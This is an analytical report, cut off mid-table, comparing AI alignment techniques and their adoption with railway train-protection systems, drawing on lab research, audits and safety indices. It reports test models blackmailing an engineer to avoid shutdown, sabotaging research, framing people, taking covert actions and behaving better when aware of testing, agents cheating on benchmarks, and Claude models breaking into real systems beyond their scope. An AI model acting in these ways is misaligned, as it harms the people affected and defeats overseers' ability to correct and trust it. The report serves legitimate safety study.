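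Anthropic developed its newer technique in response to 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, in which its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. In situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about AI in pre-training, much of it from science fiction.

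To give the model different material to fall back on, the researchers trained it on AI-written documents and stories. The documents were about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), and the stories were about AI characters who behave well. The model was trained on these as if they were ordinary pre-training text, then went through the usual post-training. In their experiments, the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these methods, together with better chat examples and more varied reinforcement learning, on every production model since Opus 4.5.

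Anthropic found the problem through an audit before release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Such an audit can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. In one method, researchers show a model many examples of a concept such as honesty and look for the pattern of activity that goes with it. They can then check for that pattern elsewhere, or strengthen or weaken it to change how the model behaves.

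### Two cheap techniques tested on small models

Inoculation prompting deals with flawed training data. A model learns to cheat if it is trained on programming examples that give the right result for the one test shown and fail on everything else. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for the cheat, then left it out when they used the finished model. The model cheated less, probably because the instruction already explained the cheating, so training did less to make it a general habit.

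They tried this on four bad habits: cheating on coding tasks, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answers in maths, and writing abusive replies to online posts. The technique reduced all four without much loss of the skills the data was meant to teach, but it could be sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, while "respond as if" worked much less well.

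The researchers suggest a quick way to choose an instruction by trying several on the model before training and keeping the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of the five cases they examined, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction brought out correlated with its later success at between 0.57 and 0.90. The evidence on how well inoculation lasts is mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that bad behaviour can remain hidden until certain prompts bring it out.

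Alignment data can be added earlier, during pre-training. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For one model, about 1% of the training data was artificial documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. On questions about similar situations, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% without the added documents. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the rate only to 31%.

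The two techniques share much with what Anthropic already does. Several of the researchers on inoculation prompting worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Tice and colleagues also tested adding the documents only at the very end of pre-training, which is close to Anthropic's training on documents about its constitution. A lab may therefore be using a similar method even where no lab has reported using exactly the published one.

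### Debate, amplification and Scientist AI

The remaining techniques aim at the harder problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares these techniques with the methods in common use.

Debate works like this:

1. A person needs to choose between two answers, for example two versions of a long computer program.
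2. Two AI systems each defend one answer and attack the other.
3. The person decides who won.
4. Training rewards the winner, so both systems get better at winning.

The person may be unable to check the whole program, but if one debater points to a faulty line, the person only has to check that line. The method relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. If a clever debater can win just as easily with a false answer, training will make both systems more persuasive without making them more honest.

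In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, then combines the results. Developers train a new model to produce the combined result directly. The person then uses that model to help with harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Developers hope that everything the final model can do derives from human supervision.

Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, avoids building a system with goals at all. One part of it generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. In the ideal version it would weigh every theory by how well the evidence supports it:

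P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

If two theories are equally likely and one gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct while the other gives it 30%, the system should report 60%. It would state its uncertainty and leave any action to others.

Labs don't use any of these three methods in full to make frontier models today. According to Dung and Mai, the leading general-purpose models get most of their abilities in pre-training and their alignment afterwards. Debate and amplification assume that a model acquires both in the same process, and Scientist AI would need new components and training from scratch. A lab could still borrow parts of these methods, such as having two models criticise each other's answers during post-training, or use a Scientist AI as a check on an ordinary model. But adopting any of them in full would be more like replacing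 a railway's signalling than adding a device to its trains.

### What the alignment tax consists of

The "tax" that a safety technique imposes can vary widely. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a rule against building AI more capable than that of 2010, which would be perfectly safe but which few developers would accept. The techniques above impose far smaller taxes.

**Computing.** Human feedback added less than 2% to the computing used to train GPT-3. Each of Tice and colleagues' pre-training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, so 1% more text would add around 200 hours. That excludes generating nearly 15 million artificial documents, about half of which they used to make models worse. Adding the documents only at the end of pre-training took one billion extra tokens, about 0.2% of the total, and worked nearly as well. After post-training, those models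 gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that saw the documents throughout pre-training.

**Capability.** Training with human feedback made GPT-3 worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the final step. In Tice and colleagues' models, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Instruction-following stayed at about 62%, but the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% in the version with documents throughout. Each version was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

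Inoculation prompting caused little loss of capability in most tests, but it made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

**Delay.** I have no figure to offer for this one, but the logic is fairly clear.

Text for pre-training has to be ready before a run that can last months, and a lab that later finds a fault in the text may have to start the run again. Adding the text late in the run avoids most of this risk. An audit comes at a worse time, when the model is finished and the lab is waiting to release it.

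**Engineering effort.** Inoculation prompting needs about one sentence per training example, plus some trial and error. Anthropic's methods take more work. For one set of chat examples, in which Claude advises users on ethical problems, the researchers built a six-step process of drafting and rewriting. Training on 3 million tokens of this text worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. Skipping the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%. The text is cheap to generate, but finding out which text works takes skilled people many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other labs may not get the same results from the same method.

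### The safety-usefulness model

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, offers a simple model of how a lab chooses among such techniques. The developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so it picks the techniques that remove the most risk per unit of usefulness lost. One way to compare these losses is by how much each technique slows the developer down. With a 20% slowdown, for example, ten months of work takes twelve and a half months.

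Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

A lab with a budget of 10 spends 4 on A and B, which together remove 10 units of risk. The remaining 6 isn't enough to buy C. The lab would also buy C if researchers halved C's cost or if the lab raised its budget to 12. People who want more safety can therefore work on making techniques cheaper or on increasing labs' budgets.

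Now suppose a regulator requires C because it is easy to check. The lab spends 8 on C and has 2 left, which is enough only for A. It now spends 9 in total, more than twice as much as before, but removes less risk (8 units).

Shlegeris thinks the model works when the developer shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry because of competitors, or when it makes concessions to safety-minded staff who choose well what to ask for. The model fails when the pressure comes from outsiders or employees with other priorities. The lab then does whatever satisfies them, so a technique's chances depend on how easy it is to explain and verify as well as on how much it burdens the lab. He expects both situations to occur. He has also become less hopeful about relying on a few insiders to apply techniques that impose little burden, and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger burdens.

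The adoption record loosely fits the model. The techniques documented in released AI systems are cheap and fit into labs' existing training, while debate, amplification and Scientist AI would require labs to change that training. But a lab with no safety budget would also have adopted human feedback, and probably deliberative alignment, because both made the product better. Their adoption therefore doesn't show how much usefulness a lab would give up for safety.

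A technique that burdens the lab and offers customers little would be a better test. Alignment audits come closest, since they take up staff time just before a release and can turn up embarrassing behaviour, which Anthropic then publishes. The audits suggest that Anthropic has a real safety budget, although it may also run them to satisfy outsiders, who can read and grade them. Outside pressure is less likely to explain Anthropic's use of documents about the constitution, which began months before it published the details. But Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to use them, since a model that doesn't blackmail people is easier to sell.

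### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a broader comparison, covering nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

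| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

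The weakest domain is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the others mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. Some experts also doubted the techniques themselves, and one objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The experts also criticised several companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

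All three leaders did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety. Shlegeris's model would predict roughly this pattern if labs were responding to outsiders, who can easily see whether a company has published a document but not whether the company could control a much more capable model. The pattern could also mean that existential safety is the harder problem.

The index is a poor guide to which alignment techniques a lab uses. Only four of its indicators concern existential safety, and none records whether a lab used a particular method to train a particular model. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and can't verify it, so a secretive company may look careless. Some indicators measure cooperation or opinion rather than safety practice. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence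 until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Would labs adopt any technique that was cheap and worked?

Optimists can point to Anthropic's response to the blackmail tests. The company reported the problem in May 2025 and released a model with new training six months later, though no law required it. Labs have selfish reasons to act this way, because customers won't trust an AI agent that might turn on them. If the optimists are right, the best way to improve safety is to invent techniques that work better and burden labs less. Ouyang and colleagues similarly warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

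Pessimists can reply that the good examples come from two companies, and that labs have not taken other cheap measures. Publishing a description of how a model should behave costs very little once a company has written one, yet the index found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Timing can matter more than money. OpenAI told the institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Even a cheap technique needs staff to apply it, and the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

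These omissions don't prove that a lab would refuse an alignment technique, because publishing a document or inviting an outside reviewer exposes a company to criticism in a way that changing its training data does not. The optimists are probably right about the leading labs when a technique fits into existing training and improves a result that staff already measure. There is much less evidence that they are right about the other companies, or about techniques whose benefits never show up in a test.

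## Whether the technique is known to work

A lab may have a better reason than cost for leaving an alignment technique unused, which is that nobody knows whether it works. Railways could seldom say this about ATP. They disagreed about what it was worth, but they could estimate how many deaths it would prevent before they installed it. Such an estimate multiplies three numbers:

harm prevented per year = failures per year × share of failures that the technique stops × average harm per failure

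Railways had evidence for all three numbers. Alignment researchers have a good deal of evidence about the second, at least for behaviour they can test, but little about the other two.

### Deaths that ATP would have prevented

Engineers understand how a driver's mistake becomes a crash, so they can go through past accidents and list the ones ATP would have stopped. The list would include a collision caused by a train running past a red signal, but not the Clapham Junction crash, where the signal itself was wrong. Dividing the deaths in the listed accidents by the number of years the list covers gives a rough estimate of the lives ATP would save each year.

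In *Estimating the consequences of accidents* (1996), Evans and Verlander made an estimate of this kind from British Rail's accident history. Their preferred figure was 3.66 deaths a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 5.89. Wide intervals are normal when a few bad accidents account for many of the deaths. Suppose that in twenty years a railway has nine preventable crashes that kill one person each and one that kills forty. The average is 2.45 deaths a year, but if the worst crash had happened just after the twenty years ended, it would have been 0.45.

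Evans and Verlander also found that ordinary probability distributions fit the number of deaths per accident well. This was useful because British Rail had left the worst crashes out of its appraisal, seeing no ready way to quantify them.

The uncertainty made little difference to the decision on ATP. If we scale up the deaths and injuries in the 1994 appraisal to match the top of the interval, the benefit-cost ratio rises only from 0.12 to 0.15.

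In the United States, the NTSB counted the accidents it had investigated since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. By August 2016 there were at least 145, which had killed about 300 people and injured 6,700, according to *Progress slow on installing key safety technology on railroads, report says* (Lowy, 2016). One was the 2015 derailment of a speeding Amtrak train in Philadelphia, which killed eight. That is about six deaths a year across all the accidents, but the average is a poor forecast because the board doesn't investigate every accident and American railroads have changed a great deal since 1969.

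The remaining evidence came from trials on two British Rail lines, which could show whether the equipment worked in daily service. The trials were too small and brief to measure a fall in deaths, since two lines would probably have no preventable fatal crash in a few years. The accident record showed how often such crashes happened.

### Three experiments in alignment training

Researchers can measure how much a technique reduces a particular kind of bad behaviour, and some of the reductions are large. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, taught OpenAI's o3 model written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations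 that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments.

Some of this improvement may disappear in real use. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that covert actions became rarer when it was more aware of being tested and more common when it was less aware. ATP doesn't have this problem because a braking computer works the same way whether or not an inspector is on the train.

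Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid harmful actions. They tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, it did so 22% of the time on average. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to act harmfully in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

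Training on the much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users matched that 1%. This result is more impressive because the conversations looked nothing like the tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem.

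The benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, though that round was mostly safety training. The researchers do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

In the third experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did the research. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions.

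The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 closes 40% of the gap to 1. For each problem, the researchers combined the shares closed on three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that greatly improved scores on two benchmarks and left a third unchanged therefore scored zero.

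For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

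Some smaller findings bear more directly on what a lab should believe. Methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others. All ten winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the tests were too small to tell whether this was chance. The monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent rerunning the same method to get a higher score by luck.

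Chen and colleagues came closest to real conditions when they had Claude Sonnet 5 finish the alignment training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The process took about 60 hours and used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Nobody deployed the experimental version, so the audit is the only evidence of how it would behave.

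### Behaviour outside the tests

Labs have begun to collect something like the railways' accident record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, so it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

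In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, this time with internet access that was given deliberately. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the public versions.

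Anthropic began using the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe months before the institute's test. The incidents show that a low blackmail rate is weak evidence about other kinds of behaviour. They don't show that the methods failed, because pursuing an assigned task too far is a different fault from blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The record is also less reliable than a railway's, because a search of transcripts can miss an intrusion, while a train crash is always noticed.

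Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that training can carry over to very different situations but not that it usually does. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This will make it harder for researchers to tell whether a model has behaved well because it recognised a test.

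The most direct assessment of how much safety comes from alignment training is a review by METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal if the risk were higher.

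The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its conclusion still counts against the view that the techniques have already proved themselves. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, the argument that they are safe weakens as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he likewise thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

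In its report, Anthropic rates the main risks in words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", whereas Evans and Verlander could give a number and an interval because they had decades of accidents to count. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

### Techniques that fail together

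AI labs combine several techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai explain why this may help less than it seems to. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one.

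Even a small overlap in when techniques fail makes combining them much less effective. Suppose that each of ten techniques still fails 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases something happens that defeats them all. The probability that all ten fail is then about 1%, because the chance of ten separate failures is negligible by comparison. Two completely independent techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would do as well.

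Dung and Mai asked which conditions might defeat each of seven alignment techniques. This table shows five of the techniques. Representation engineering means finding and adjusting a model's internal pattern for a concept such as honesty.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities grow extremely far or fast | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
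| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad habit spreads to other behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |

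Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback, so using both adds little protection. Combining debate with representation engineering adds much more, since only the last condition may defeat both. Scientist AI holds up best under these conditions, but labs would have to give up far more capability to use it.

The entries are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. A technique that "may fail" could still work most of the time. But the pattern is plausible because the techniques that need few resources all adjust the same kind of model in similar ways. Lindsey's concern about generalisation also applies to the one condition that threatens four of the five.

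ATP adds so much safety because it rarely fails at the same time as the driver. The driver's fatigue or distraction doesn't affect the braking computer. The exception is a signalling fault, like the one at Clapham Junction, which gives both the wrong information.

### What "known technique" means for trains and for models

When people call an alignment method "known", they usually mean that researchers have published it and shown that it changes a model's behaviour. ATP was known in a stronger sense, because engineers could explain why it would work on a train they had not tested.

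*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers reach this kind of confidence in systems such as aircraft flight control. They study the system's operating environment, list the ways the system could cause harm, and write safety requirements that cover each one. Then they design the system and verify that it meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from requirements that missed something, never from a failure in that last step. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

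ATP suits this process well. The danger is that a train runs past a certain point, the requirement is that it stops in time, and engineers use a braking calculation to verify that it will. They can't verify an AI model in the same way because they don't understand in detail how it produces its behaviour. Identifying the dangers and setting the requirements are also hard, since customers use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer can't list in advance.

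Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting a system that nobody fully understands with a guard, a simpler component that keeps it within safe limits. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor, for instance, by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling everything in the core. ATP is such a guard, so its nearest equivalent in AI may be a barrier around the model, such as cutting off its internet access, rather than alignment training. Engineers can test a barrier much more thoroughly than a model's intentions, although the misconfigured security tests show that barriers still need to be tested.

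Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They point out that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. They say much of the work on safety arguments for frontier AI instead treats a model as safe to release because its developer has looked for problems and found none. This criticism is partly unfair to the research on blackmail, where Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which makes it hard to predict when the methods will stop working.

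Some alignment methods are known to work against particular faults. Researchers can be confident that the right training makes a current model less likely to blackmail someone in a test, but not that it would prevent a much more capable model from causing a catastrophe. A lab that declines a technique because of this doubt differs from a railway that declined ATP, which was known to work.

### When doubt is a reason to wait

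Doubt about whether a technique works is not enough to justify leaving it unused. The lab also has to weigh the harm the technique might prevent against its price. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a technique has a one in five chance of working and would prevent $500 million of expected harm to society if it did. Its expected benefit is $100 million. If it costs $1 million, the lab should use it now and study afterwards whether it works.

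If the technique costs $200 million, using it immediately would be a bad bet. But an experiment that costs $10 million and settles the question is a good one. Four times in five the lab spends $10 million and learns that the technique doesn't work. One time in five it gains a technique worth $300 million more than it costs. The average gain is:

0.2 × (500 − 200) − 10 = $50 million

Waiting makes sense here because the answer will change what the lab does. It stops making sense if nobody runs the experiment, or if the harm that could happen in the meantime outweighs the gain from waiting. A lab that has cited the same doubt for years without paying for a test is using it as an excuse.

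A lab also has good reason to hold back an easy technique if it might hide a problem. Training on near-copies of a test does this. Inoculation prompting is harder to judge. It takes so little effort that ordinary doubt about its benefits is a poor reason to refuse it, but bad behaviour may remain and appear only in response to certain prompts. A lab could reasonably wait until it had a way to look for those prompts.

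A railway pilot project tests finished equipment on a working line, and the equivalent for an alignment technique would be a trial in real use. A lab could pre-train one model and then finish training two copies, one with the technique and one without, which would avoid paying for pre-training twice. It could then randomly assign its own staff's requests to the two versions and have reviewers count the harmful or unauthorised actions without knowing which version had taken them. Outside testers could also try both versions on tests that the technique's inventors had never seen.

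Such a trial would have to be large. If the ordinary version takes an unauthorised action once in 100,000 sessions and the technique halves that rate, the lab needs about 4.7 million sessions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would expect about 47 unauthorised actions from the ordinary version and half as many from the version with the technique. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that a leading lab could count unauthorised actions on this scale.

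The trial would measure near misses, as a railway does when it counts signals passed at danger. Railways know roughly how often a missed signal ends in a crash, but nobody knows how many unauthorised actions by an AI model correspond to one disaster. A successful pilot on one railway line is good evidence for the next, because the physics of braking is the same everywhere. An AI lab, however, would need to repeat the trial for each substantially more capable model.

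## Who pays, who benefits and what competitors do

A safety technique can work and be worth its cost to society, yet go unused because the company that would pay for it gets too little of the benefit. American railroads had this problem wherever they shared track. Each frontier lab can adopt a technique on its own, but labs worry about falling behind rivals that don't adopt it.

### Track and trains with different owners

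ATP needs equipment both on the track and on the trains. If trains run evenly over the whole network, then:

share of journeys protected = share of track equipped × share of trains equipped

Automatic train protection works only when both the track and the train are equipped, so equipping half of each protects only a quarter of journeys. The first company to invest gets little for its money until the others follow.

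In the United States, track and trains often have different owners. The seven largest freight railroads own about two-thirds of the country's 140,810 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Amtrak, the national passenger operator, has the right to run its trains on freight lines. In 1997, after a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed eight commuter passengers, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require train control on all track that carries commuter or intercity passenger trains.

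The regulator replied in 1998 that passenger operators could not make these lines much safer "absent parallel investments by freight operators", which often owned the lines or ran most of the trains on them. It hoped for cheaper technology and joint commitments. It also feared that if passenger operators had to pay, they would cut services and passengers would switch to more dangerous ways of travelling.

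Freight railroads had less to gain from the equipment. Federal rules let trains that had it run at 80 miles per hour or more, which is useful for passenger trains but not for freight. The cost of equipping freight locomotives was reportedly one reason the line at Chatsworth, California, had no automatic train stop when a commuter train hit a freight train there in 2008.

Congress then required both sides to invest, but their equipment still had to work together. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020), a review by the audit office of Congress, calls the owner of a line the host and a company that runs trains on it the tenant. The 42 railroads covered by the law mostly chose among three systems, one that locates trains by satellite and two that use equipment on the track. A locomotive must stay protected when it crosses from one company's line to another's, so hosts and tenants had to test their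 equipment together, first in field trials and then in regular service. By the end of 2019 they had begun this work for more than 98% of host-tenant pairs, but only 17 of the 31 hosts required to do it had finished with at least one tenant.

The government eased the burden on some of the companies with the least to gain. It provided about $2 billion of the total cost of about $14 billion through loans and grants, mostly for commuter lines. It also exempted trains that travel less than 20 miles on the equipped track, as the small railroads' association had requested.

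British Rail owned and ran both the track and the trains, so it could weigh the whole cost of ATP against the whole benefit. At privatisation, Railtrack took over the track and signals, three leasing companies took most of the passenger trains, and about 25 operating companies hired the trains and ran services under franchises that typically lasted around seven years. Train protection equipment can last 25 years, so an operator that paid for it would have left most of the benefit to its successors.

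This split made the companies less likely to install protection voluntarily after the 1995 refusal, but it doesn't explain the refusal itself, which rested on an appraisal for the whole railway. The 1999 regulations dealt with the split by barring operators from running a train without a protection system and barring the track company from allowing it.

### A game between two labs

A frontier lab can train its own model to behave well without needing anyone else's equipment, whatever other labs do. But if alignment work delays the model or makes it less capable, some customers may go to a rival that skipped the work.

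Suppose that two labs each decide whether to adopt an alignment technique. The figures are made up:

- Adopting the technique costs a lab $30 million.
- It saves that lab $30 million in expected losses from accidents with its own model.
- It also saves the other lab $30 million, because a disaster at one company would bring distrust and stricter rules for both.
- A lab that adopts alone loses $20 million in profit to its rival.

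The table shows what each lab gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.

| | Lab B adopts | Lab B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts | A +30, B +30 | A −20, B +50 |
| Lab A does not adopt | A +50, B −20 | A 0, B 0 |

If B adopts, A makes $50 million by not adopting and $30 million by adopting. If B doesn't adopt, A breaks even by not adopting and loses $20 million by adopting. Either way, A does better by not adopting, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts, although each would be $30 million better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

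More generally, a lab adopts when its own savings exceed the cost of the technique plus the profit it would lose to its rival. There are several ways to get there:

| Change | Lab's own savings, including any fine avoided | Cost plus profit lost to the rival | Does the lab adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $50m | No |
| Researchers halve the alignment tax | $30m | $25m | Yes |
| The lab becomes liable for $25m more of the expected harm | $55m | $50m | Yes |
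| A mandate carries an expected fine of $25m | $55m | $50m | Yes |

A quicker and cheaper technique lowers the alignment tax, reducing both the lab's costs and the business it loses to rivals. Liability makes the lab pay for harm to outsiders, which is otherwise not part of its payoff in the game.

A shared mandate gives each lab some assurance that its rival will bear the same cost, but only if the penalty is large enough. In this example, a lab saves $20 million by ignoring the mandate, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed that. SB 53, the California law that requires frontier labs to publish and follow safety frameworks, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

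The labs might also cooperate without a law, because they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each lab adopts the method until the other cheats by skipping it, then stops for good. A lab that cheats gains an extra $20 million once, then gives up $30 million on every later model. Cheating therefore loses money overall if the lab values a dollar of profit from the next model at more than 40 cents of profit from the current one. But a lab that expects the winner of the current race to take the whole market may not care much about later models. Each lab must also see whether the other is using the method, which is hard because most training happens in secret.

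An agreement between labs won't help if the technique mainly protects outsiders. If adopting it cost a lab $30 million and saved that lab and its rival $10 million each, two labs that both adopted it would each spend $30 million to save $20 million. Both would then be better off avoiding it, however much it was worth to everyone else.

### Promises to pause

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several labs promised to pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises, and that some had made them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has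 long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the labs' own documents largely support its account of these changes.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions matched levels of capability with the safety measures each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment in February with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

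In the promises about competitors, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could either replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or about double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
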